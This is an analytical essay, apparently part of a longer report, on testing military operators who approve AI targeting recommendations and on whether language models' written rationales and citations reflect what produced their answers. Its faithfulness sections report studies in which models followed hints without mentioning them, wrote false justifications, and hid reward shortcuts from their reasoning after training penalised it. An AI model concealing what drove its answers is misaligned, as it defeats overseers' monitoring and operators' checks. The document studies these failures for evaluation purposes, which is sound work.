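Standard SAGAT questions cover the situation, not the agent. If the evaluator asked the officer who uses the warehouse, she would say the rocket unit. He would know that she was wrong, but not whether she had misread a report or trusted a recommendation based on an outdated record. He could add questions about the agent, such as which records the recommendation depends on and how old they are. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) adapted SAGAT in a similar way to compare explanation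 techniques, but noted that SAGAT is highly intrusive because it interrupts the task.

Reviews disagree about how much harm SAGAT's interruption does. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the screens on and asks people questions while they work. It may suit operators who are free to look things up, but it detected expected differences in only 64 per cent of cases. It also hurt performance or added to workload in 6 of 15 studies, whereas none of 11 studies found such an effect from SAGAT.

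### Errors the operator should catch

An officer might predict the agent's recommendations perfectly and still approve a bad strike. She could know that the agent recommends a strike whenever a site record lists a rocket store, but not notice that a record is out of date. To test whether operators notice errors, an evaluator has to plant some and count how many they catch.

Hoffman and colleagues list a related exercise, the glitch detector task, in which people look for what is wrong with an explanation. A more useful test for military purposes is to plant ("seed") wrong recommendations among right ones and have operators accept or reject each. The results depend heavily on what the evaluator counts.

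In a hypothetical test, an operator works through two equally difficult sets of 100 recommendations, one without rationales and one with them. In each set, 80 recommendations are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 84 | 84 |
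| Reliance (recommendations followed) | 80 | 88 |
| Discrimination (gap between acceptance rates) | 50 points | 35 points |
| d' | 1.53 | 1.39 |

A correct decision means accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one. The operator made 84 correct decisions both without the rationales (72 plus 12) and with them (76 plus 8). Her reliance rose from 80 to 88, which a programme manager might report as growing trust. She accepted four more right recommendations, but also four more wrong ones, an increase of half, from 8 to 12. If the recommendations are for strikes, she has hit four more real rocket stores and four more buildings that she should have left alone, and few commanders would think the first makes up for the second.

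Discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, does reflect the change, falling from 50 points to 35. But the gap may have shrunk either because the operator became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones or because she became more willing to accept recommendations in general.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, applies it to the monitoring of AI systems. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some impression of soundness and that she accepts those above a certain threshold. Her impressions of right and wrong recommendations form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The measure d' (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

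d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here a hit is accepting a right recommendation and a false alarm is accepting a wrong one. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. Without rationales, d' is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.53. With rationales, it is 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.39. An operator who could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones would have a d' of 0, however often she accepted them.

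The fall in d' is small. Had it stayed at 1.53 while the operator accepted 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations, she would have accepted about 96 per cent of the right ones, and the gap would still have fallen to 36 points. Nearly all of the narrowing in this example therefore comes from a lower threshold for accepting recommendations. The rationales made her more willing to accept advice and slightly reduced her ability to tell good advice from bad, which an explanation is supposed to improve.

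One operator's results would not be enough to show even this. With only 20 wrong recommendations, each d' has a standard error of about 0.35, so an evaluator could not tell whether a fall of 0.14 was due to chance. She would need many operators or many more cases.

An operator may do well on either measure because she understands the agent or because she knows the area herself. To find out which, the evaluator has to combine seeded errors with prediction questions. Hoffman and colleagues also recommend using more than one method, and cite a study in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

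### Testing a unit before deployment

A unit about to receive an agent could build its test from recorded exercises, where the staff know what was in every building. The evaluators would plant faults in the material the agent reads, such as a site record two years out of date, a report about a different warehouse, or one informant's story filed twice as if it came from two people. They would run the agent and keep the cases in which the fault led it to a wrong recommendation. Editing the agent's final text would be quicker but less realistic, because the edited rationale might contain clues that a real failure would not.

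Each operator would see a random mixture of sound and faulty cases, some with a rationale and some without, under the time limits she would face in the field. She would accept or reject every recommendation before answering questions about what the agent would do with different inputs, since those questions could alert her to weaknesses she would otherwise have missed. She would see her scores at the end, as Chromik and colleagues' participants did, because seeing the scores lowered those participants' confidence.

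The number of seeded errors depends on what the unit wants to establish. Suppose an operator catches all of them. (A miss here means accepting a seeded error, which the formula for d' counts as a false alarm.) If her true miss rate is p, the chance that she catches n errors in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

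p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 errors this gives 4.9 per cent, so an operator who catches all 60 could still have a true miss rate that high. When there are no misses, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of errors. It is nearly 10 per cent for 30 errors, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300. A single miss in 60 raises the limit to nearly 8 per cent.

An operator who misses 5 per cent of an agent's errors may still miss too many. If the agent makes 1,000 strike recommendations and 200 are wrong, the operator will approve ten bad strikes at that rate.

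Identifying a poor operator takes much less testing than certifying a good one. The operator in the example, who accepted 40 per cent of wrong recommendations even without rationales, would have less than a one in a hundred chance of catching ten seeded errors in a row. A unit with only one free afternoon could therefore still run a useful test.

Pooling results across a unit saves time but makes it hard to judge individual operators. If twelve operators each catch five errors out of five, the unit has a perfect score on 60. But an operator who misses one error in five on average still has a 33 per cent chance of catching all five. The 60 errors also need to be varied. If they all involve stale site records, a perfect score is no evidence that operators would catch a report about the wrong building.

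The sound cases matter as much as the faulty ones, because an operator who rejects everything never misses an error. They also take up most of the testing time. If one case in five is faulty, 60 errors require 300 cases, which at five minutes each is 25 hours of work per operator. Making half the cases faulty would cut this to ten hours, but if the agent is usually right in the field, the test would probably overstate the share of errors operators catch there. In experiments on visual search, including simulated baggage screening, people miss more targets when targets are rare.

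Airport security services test their staff by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the scans they check every day. A targeting cell could insert false recommendations in exercises, but could hardly do so in live operations, where an operator might act on one before anyone stopped her.

Any change of model puts the results in doubt. The new model may fail on different cases and write more persuasive rationales for its failures, so the unit would have to repeat at least part of the test. Units are unlikely to keep giving every operator a 25-hour test if they adopt new models as quickly as the Pentagon wants. A short test for serious weaknesses is more realistic.

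### What military evaluators do now

Published military work on language models has so far concentrated on rating their outputs. *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), which received funding from the US Office of Naval Research, treats a model's answers as evidence to examine after the fact. The researchers collected 240 prompts and answers, including questions from maritime and military-adjacent settings, such as whether an approaching object is a ship and whether to engage an adversary's vessel or retreat. Three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including plausibility, how well it supported understanding, and how clearly it showed its sources and assumptions.

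The raters scored 14.6 per cent of the answers highly for plausibility, support for understanding and usefulness for action, but poorly for how clearly the answers showed what they were based on. A satisfaction questionnaire would probably not have revealed this weakness.

But the raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The six scales scored between 0.04 and 0.23, and support for understanding scored 0.10. Nias and colleagues attribute this to real ambiguity in the answers. They may be right, but their raters overlapped so unevenly that noise could account for much of the disagreement. Either way, one reader's opinion that an answer is easy to understand doesn't reliably predict another reader's.

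The raters in the study judged how a decision-maker would be likely to interpret each answer, but nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation. An experiment could check the raters' predictions, and the polished answers with unclear grounds would be good test material. An evaluator could identify which of those answers were wrong, mix the wrong ones with sound answers, and count how many of the wrong ones serving officers accept.

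According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, NATO's Science and Technology Organization published a study in January 2026 on balancing human decisions with increasingly autonomous systems. A task group under its Human Factors and Medicine Panel conducted the study. For an advisory agent, part of that balance is how much explanation the interface displays. It could show a one-line reason, a full rationale, or a rationale with the log of every search behind it. Designers could test each level on a different group of operators, using the same seeded errors, and keep the one that gives the highest d' in the time available. Asking operators which level they find clearest would be easier, but such self-ratings were only weakly related to prediction scores in the experiment by Baer and colleagues.

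## Whether a written rationale reports what produced the recommendation

The warehouse officer would probably fail a prediction test because the rationale she reads omits the record that determined the recommendation. Researchers can test a rationale without an operator by changing part of a model's input, seeing whether its answer changes, and checking whether its explanation mentions what they changed.

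### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reports what produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing a reader finds it. The warehouse rationale is very plausible but much less faithful because it omits the database entry.

Nothing in the way a language model generates text guarantees that its explanations report what produced its recommendations. The model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) by carrying out billions of arithmetic operations on everything in its context, and a database entry may slightly affect a great many of them. When the model later writes that it recommends a strike "because" lorries arrive after dark, traces of that arithmetic are still available to it, so its explanation may well be accurate. However, training can favour explanations that are merely plausible, since the people who rate a model's answers can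 see whether its reasons sound good but not whether they are the ones that produced the answer.

### Which text the operator sees

A model's reasons can reach a reader in four forms:

- the chain of thought, which the model writes before its answer
- a summary of the chain of thought, which a second model may write
- the explanation in the final answer
- a rationale written afterwards, when somebody asks for one

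The chain of thought can influence a model's answer because it is in the context when the model writes the answer, but reasons written after the recommendation come too late to influence it. If the final answer opens with "Strike the warehouse", the model writes the rest with that line in its context and is far more likely to support it than undermine it. A rationale written an hour later may be even less reliable, because by then the software running the model may have trimmed the context or passed the question to a different model.

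Operators usually see the explanation in the final answer, sometimes with a summary of the chain of thought. Few would have time to read the whole chain. In *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the median length of the models' reasoning on a single multiple-choice question ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, or roughly 600 to 2,900 words. Developers can also limit how much reasoning there is to see. Google Cloud's documentation for its Gemini models lists settings from "high" down to "minimal", which uses as few tokens as possible for thinking.

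Even the full chain of thought can mislead a reader who doesn't know the agent's instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses "faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that a model's output stays true to a source document. For one class of sources, 65.1 per cent of a Claude Sonnet model's reasoning texts contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from the source. This reasoning looks responsible, and only someone who has seen the original instruction can tell that the model has not followed it. An agent told to summarise enemy propaganda accurately could fail in the same way, and the officer reading the summary might never see that instruction.

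### The hint test

The most common test of faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to D.
4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the hint.

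Only the hint differs between the two versions, so the hint is almost certainly what made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. (A few answers may switch by chance.)

In 2025 Anthropic ran this test on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1. Claude's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. When the hint told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so an operator cannot assume that a long explanation is complete.

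Whether a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint also seems to depend heavily on whether the hint helps the model. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logic puzzles. R1's reasoning acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6 per cent of cases, but helpful hints in fewer than 2 per cent. The helpful hints still affected R1, which rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had one. For an agent looking for rocket stores, a record that lists a building as a rocket store is more like a helpful hint than a harmful one.

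Young's study is the largest of the three. It tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six types of hint and found 10,276 cases in which the hint changed the answer. A judge model classified the chain of thought as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not acknowledge the hints more often than smaller ones.

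Young also searched separately for telltale words, such as "professor", in the thinking text and in the final answer.

| Model | Thinking text mentions the hint | Final answer mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
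| Average of all 12 models | about 87.5% | about 28.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful chain of thought of the 12 models, but its final answers mentioned the hint only about one time in twenty. An armed force that chose an agent for the quality of its reasoning text but showed operators only the final answer could lose nearly all of the benefit.

Young's interpretation of the gap as systematic suppression goes further than the data support. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to contain any reasons. An agent that has to write a 300-word rationale might mention more. The word search is also crude, because a model can mention the professor only to dismiss his opinion.

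The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how researchers count it. A second method, which combined word patterns with a panel of three judge models, put the overall rate for the chains of thought at 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7. On the professor hints alone, the two methods gave 97.3 and 53.9 per cent. R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Anthropic's, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to R1 and a broader definition of acknowledgement. No single percentage describes how faithful a model is. The studies agree that reasoning text often omits something that changed the answer, and that how often this happens varies widely between models and types of hint.

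The newest models Young tested date from early 2026. An armed force that adopts new models quickly will usually be using models that no published hint test covers.

### Contradictions without planted hints

Anthropic acknowledges that exam questions with planted hints are artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked 15 leading models, and one without chat training for comparison, pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where giving the same answer to both is a contradiction.

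One pair of questions compared the Ajay River, in India, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the published example, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, this time reasoning that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either explanation might satisfy someone who read it alone, but the model can't have been applying a consistent rule. In other pairs, models kept the same argument but changed the facts, giving the same film a different release date in each answer.

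The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors fitted a general leaning towards answering yes or no on that kind of question. Of 4,834 pairs, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49 per cent, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42 per cent, R1 on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04 per cent (two pairs).

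The paired questions only detect influences strong enough to make a model contradict itself. A model passes if it gives consistent answers for a reason it never writes down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's very low rate is therefore compatible with its result on the hint test, where it failed to mention the hint three times out of four. Arcuschin and colleagues accordingly treat consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

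They also consider the innocent explanation that rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls. They think this is unlikely to explain all of the leaning, partly because they could detect some of it in the model's internal activity before the model wrote any reasoning.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Other tests alter the reasoning instead of the question. In 2023 a team at Anthropic led by Tamera Lanham cut a model's chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them, or replaced them with dots, then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stayed the same, the original reasoning had probably not contributed much to it.

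Studies of whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer have found that this depends heavily on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well, but a model can also keep writing long after settling on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which harder problems and training specifically for reasoning made answers depend more on the written steps, while larger models without that training bypassed them. An agent working out which of six routes a convoy could have taken probably needs its written steps, but it may not need them to recognise a familiar pattern in three reports.

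Getting the same answer after altering or removing a model's written reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. If the evidence for an answer is overwhelming, the model might reach it despite the changes, as a competent analyst would with damaged notes. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already leaned strongly towards one answer, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when they leaned weakly.

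*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a related test in which an evaluator changes the factors presented as decisive in a model's chain of thought and checks whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. If the warehouse agent wrote that the lorries were decisive, it should stop recommending a strike when the evaluator removes them.

Both methods can identify stated reasons that made no difference to the recommendation, but neither reliably identifies reasons the explanation leaves out. The warehouse rationale might pass both tests even though it omits the database entry. Suppose the agent needs both the lorries and the database entry to recommend a strike. Removing the lorries would change the recommendation, as the rationale implies, but the evaluator would still have no reason to check the database.

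### How training changes written reasoning

A model's written reasoning also depends on what its developers reward during training. Anthropic suspected that models would mention hints more often if they had to rely on their reasoning more, so it trained Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems and rewarded correct answers. The rate of mentions rose at first, by a relative 63 per cent on one set of questions and 41 per cent on another, but levelled off at 28 and 20 per cent respectively despite further training.

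In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. They often wrote false justifications instead. In one example, a model had to choose which of four things increases cancer risk, and a hint pointed to fish. The model argued at length for fish and never mentioned the hint.

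Training can also act on the reasoning text directly, which tends to make the text look better without improving the model's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning over the training run, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

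This run was small and did not contribute to any product. But in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The penalised model would have seemed to be improving to someone reading its reasoning.

Similar accidents have affected released models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a 2026 post on an AI safety forum, collects the company's disclosures. Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward signal during training, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Commenters disagree about how much harm this did. One argues that it had no effect because the affected tasks, such as office work, were about completing a job, so the content of the reasoning was irrelevant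 to the score. Another replies that a scoring model would naturally mark down any stated intention to cheat. The post suggests that Anthropic's training does discourage models from writing out their reasoning, but mostly for reasons other than this error.

These findings are also a reason to protect reasoning text, because it is useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from March 2025, found that reading a model's chain of thought can catch cheating far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. A defence ministry buying an agent could reasonably ask the developer whether training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, since it could not find this out from the agent's rationales, however many it collected.

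### Whether an omission is unfaithful

The hint test assumes that an explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out something that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) dispute this assumption in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of simultaneous operations, so a few paragraphs of text can only be a compressed version of it. In their view, an explanation that omits something may be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes.

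Their first piece of evidence is that the tests disagree. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings and 60 per cent in one, so reasoning that never mentioned the hint had still helped to produce those answers.

They also introduce a metric, faithful@k, which is the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. If n runs switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, then for each question

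faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The metric averages this over all the questions. Suppose that 20 runs switch and 2 of them mention the hint. Then faithful@1 is 10 per cent, faithful@5 is 45 per cent and faithful@10 is 76 per cent.

With the professor hint, faithful@k rose to nearly 90 per cent at k = 16 for Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50 per cent for two Llama models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the models' reasoning involves the hint but often doesn't have room to mention it. The rise is weaker evidence than it seems, because faithful@k increases with k whenever some runs mention the hint and others don't, as the example with 20 runs shows. This would happen even if a model mentioned hints at random. The 90 per cent figure also depends on a judge model with a precision of 36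 per cent, so nearly two-thirds of the mentions it identified were not real.

The pair's better evidence against pure chance is that the curve rose for some hints but stayed almost flat for others, such as the metadata hint, a line of computer-readable tags that contains the answer. The small models almost never mentioned this hint, however many explanations the researchers sampled. Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained for reasoning, mentioned it more as the sample grew, though the gain was smaller than with the professor hint.

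A third experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, given a version of the question and a chain of thought. Then

direct effect = p(with hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

The "hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, and the researchers used only chains of thought that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, meaning that the hint shaped the reasoning, which then influenced the answer. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger. The researchers think this hint encourages a model to write its justification after the fact.

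Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make an explanation false. Every sentence in the warehouse rationale, for example, is true. But the difference matters less to an operator than to a researcher. The operator has to be able to say what the recommendation is based on and what would change it, and an incomplete rationale can prevent this as thoroughly as a false one. The metric also describes a situation she is rarely in, because the agent normally gives her one explanation. With 16, she might well find one that mentions the deciding factor.

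### Whether human staff do any better

A commander might accept all of this and point out that staff officers also give reasons that are not their real ones. Molly Kovite, a military lawyer, makes this case in *I, Black Box* (2019), an article that predates chatbots. She argues that armed forces overestimate how well people can explain their decisions.

She describes an experiment that closely resembles a hint test, but with people. Students memorised pairs of words, and those who had learned "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely as the others to answer "Tide" when asked to name a laundry detergent. When asked why, they said that they liked the box or that their mothers used it, and none mentioned the word pair. The experiment appears in a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who concluded that people often explain their behaviour by choosing a cause that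 seems plausible.

In another experiment, people looked at photographs of two women and chose the one they found more attractive. The researcher sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap 25 per cent of the time. The other times, they readily explained a choice they had not made, for example by saying that they liked the woman's earrings or that she seemed approachable.

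The objection is correct as far as it goes, and it would be unfair to reject agents because their explanations fall short of a standard that people don't meet either. But Kovite also notes that people report an influence accurately when it was noticeable and they find it plausible that it would have affected them. A human analyst who had looked up the warehouse in a site database and found it listed as a rocket store would meet both conditions. She might forget to mention the record, or hide it, but she would probably be aware of it, unlike the students with the word pair. R1 showed almost the opposite pattern in Cornish and Rogers's puzzles, where it hardly ever acknowledged the hints that helped it.

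Language models have not met some of Kovite's hopes for machines. She discusses the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. When an aircrew member asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians, the man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile. Kovite thought a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning or to look for evidence that confirms what it already expects. But Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its interpretation of "south of" so that it could keep answering no, and *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes the same bias in language models.

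Headquarters have also had a long time to adapt to the weaknesses of human explanations. A commander knows which of her officers tend to exaggerate, and a second analyst with different habits may notice what the first one missed. But one language-model agent may serve every targeting cell in a theatre, and if its rationales leave out site records in one cell, they probably do so in all of them.

Kovite's argument that machine decisions may be easier to correct still holds in one respect. An evaluator can rerun an agent a hundred times with and without a particular record to see whether it changes the recommendation, which is impossible with a human analyst. The agent's own explanation contributes nothing to what the evaluator learns from these reruns.

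### The database entry

The metadata hint is the closest published equivalent to the warehouse database entry, since both are structured data that a model reads in its context. In Young's test the chains of thought acknowledged the hint 69.9 per cent of the time, while Zaman and Srivastava's small models almost never mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) finds that the way a cue reaches a model also affects how faithful its chain of thought is.

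There are reasons to expect that an agent would disclose its use of a database entry more often than these models disclosed their use of hints. A site record is legitimate evidence, unlike an answer key inside an exam question, and the agent's instructions probably require it to cite evidence. The agent also ran the query itself, so both the query and its result are in the context.

Other features of the case suggest that the rationale might omit the entry. The entry agrees with the three reports, so it resembles the helpful hints that R1 left out. The operator reads the final answer, where Young found far fewer mentions than in the thinking text. In a long run, the harness may also have replaced the entry with a summary such as "known storage site", so the context no longer shows the description's source or age when the model writes its rationale.

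Even a rationale that mentioned the entry might not help the officer enough. If it listed "site records consistent with military use" as the last of four supporting points, it would pass a test that only checks for mentions, but she would have no reason to think that this point decided the outcome.

A unit can measure all this for its own agent by adapting the hint test. Suppose its evaluators run the warehouse case 50 times with the stale entry and 50 times with a corrected one. The agent recommends a strike in 45 runs with the stale entry but only 5 with the corrected one, so the entry clearly affects the recommendation. The evaluators then find that 9 of the 45 rationales for a strike with the stale entry give the site record as a reason. An officer who receives one of these rationales has a one in five chance of learning about the record. If the agent wrote five rationales for a strike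 in separate runs with the stale entry, the chance that at least one would mention the record is about 67 per cent.

If none of the 45 rationales mentioned the record, generating more would be very unlikely to help. Instead, the unit could have the interface show, next to the rationale, every database record the agent retrieved and when each was last updated.

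## What source citations let an operator check

Checking the three reports that the warehouse rationale cited would not have revealed the database entry behind the recommendation. An operator can ask three separate questions about a cited source:

- Existence: is there such a document?
- Support: does the document back up the sentence that cites it?
- Influence: would the recommendation have been different without it?

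She can settle existence and support by opening the document. She cannot settle influence that way, however carefully she reads.

### How citations get into a rationale

Some systems find documents first and write from them. Others write first and look for sources afterwards.

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe an offline assistant for image analysts in the Brazilian Air Force that retrieves passages from the service's manuals before answering. Software cuts the manuals into passages of about 1,024 tokens in advance. When an analyst asks a question, a fast search picks the 20 passages closest to it in meaning, and a slower, more precise model scores those 20 again. The language model then receives at most five of them, with an instruction to name its sources. The analyst can trace an answer to its passage in the manual, but if the sixth-ranked passage contained an important exception,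 neither she nor the language model would see it. In a pilot, the assistant scored 8 out of 10, the same as four analysts working from the manual, but the pilot did not test analysts using the assistant.

In some systems, the model drafts its answer before a separate step searches for documents that match each sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that such citations are unfaithful by design, because the model finished the answer before the search began.

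Citations added after an answer is written can still be useful. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared them with citations produced during writing, mostly using the same small Llama model. On one set of general questions, the most advanced method that cited afterwards included 75 per cent of the sources a good answer should have cited, against 37 per cent for the one that cited while writing. On a set of factual claims, citing while writing was more accurate but covered far fewer sources. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work. That may suit a reader who wants to verify facts, but it is poor advice for an operator who wants to know what a recommendation depends on, because none of the study's measures tested whether the cited sources influenced the answer.

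A system can also add citations just to score well. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) presents a fact-checking pipeline whose last step repairs the format of citations so that an automatic scorer will count them. The paper says this step does not check whether the evidence supports the sentence. A defence ministry that compared products by their citation scores could therefore buy one that scored well because of formatting repairs.

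### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually measure how well citations support claims using two metrics. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are supported by their cited sources. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose an agent recommends watching a bridge and gives four reasons.

| Claim | Cited reports | What the reports contain |
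|---|---|---|
| Engineers strengthened the bridge in March | A | A supports the claim |
| Two tank transporters crossed on Tuesday | B, C | Both support the claim |
| There is a fuel depot 4 km to the north | D | D puts the depot 14 km away |
| The unit moves mostly at night | None | |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50 per cent. Three of the four citations are good, so precision is 75 per cent. An officer who only opened the links would overrate this rationale, because the claim about night movements has no link.

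The warehouse rationale scores 100 per cent on both measures. Recall here covers only the claims that the agent wrote down, so it doesn't measure whether the rationale is complete. Saxena and colleagues instead define recall as the share of the sources on a reference list that the answer cites. By that definition, recall would fall to 75 per cent if the list for the warehouse contained the three reports and the database entry. But whoever drew up the list would have to know that the entry mattered.

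### How often cited sources support the text

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on research questions from a pool of 130. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. Software then paired every claim with its link and fetched the page, and a judge model assessed whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

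| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An operator who opens a cited page only long enough to see that it covers the right subject learns little about whether the claim is true.

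When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Although the links remained relevant, this drop is a concern for agents that query many databases before recommending anything. A longer search may still find facts that a shorter one would miss.

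The judging was strict because it counted uncertain cases as failures and applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. Other methods give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with search.

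Errors also build up when several agents work in sequence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading open-source research systems in which some agents search, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Citation recall was 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

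Hirsch and colleagues then traced each error to the agent that introduced it, using an automatic method that matched human annotators' verdicts on 76 per cent of 50 test sentences. In AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of the excerpts copied from a single document had lost important context, but 70.8 per cent of sampled sentences in the notes, which combine several documents, contained a mistake. When the researchers gave the orchestrator the excerpts instead of the notes on a larger set of questions, recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 per cent. The 5.2-point gain in recall is only slightly larger than its standard error of about four points, so part of it may be chance.

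A military interface could do the same by showing the original sentence from a report beside the claim that cites it. The officer reading about the bridge would then see "14 km" next to "4 km" without opening the report.

These studies used public web pages and models that are now outdated. An agent that searches a closed archive of intelligence reports might do better, since software can check every report number against the archive. That check would confirm that a cited report exists, but not that it supports the agent's claim.

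### Sources that support the answer but did not produce it

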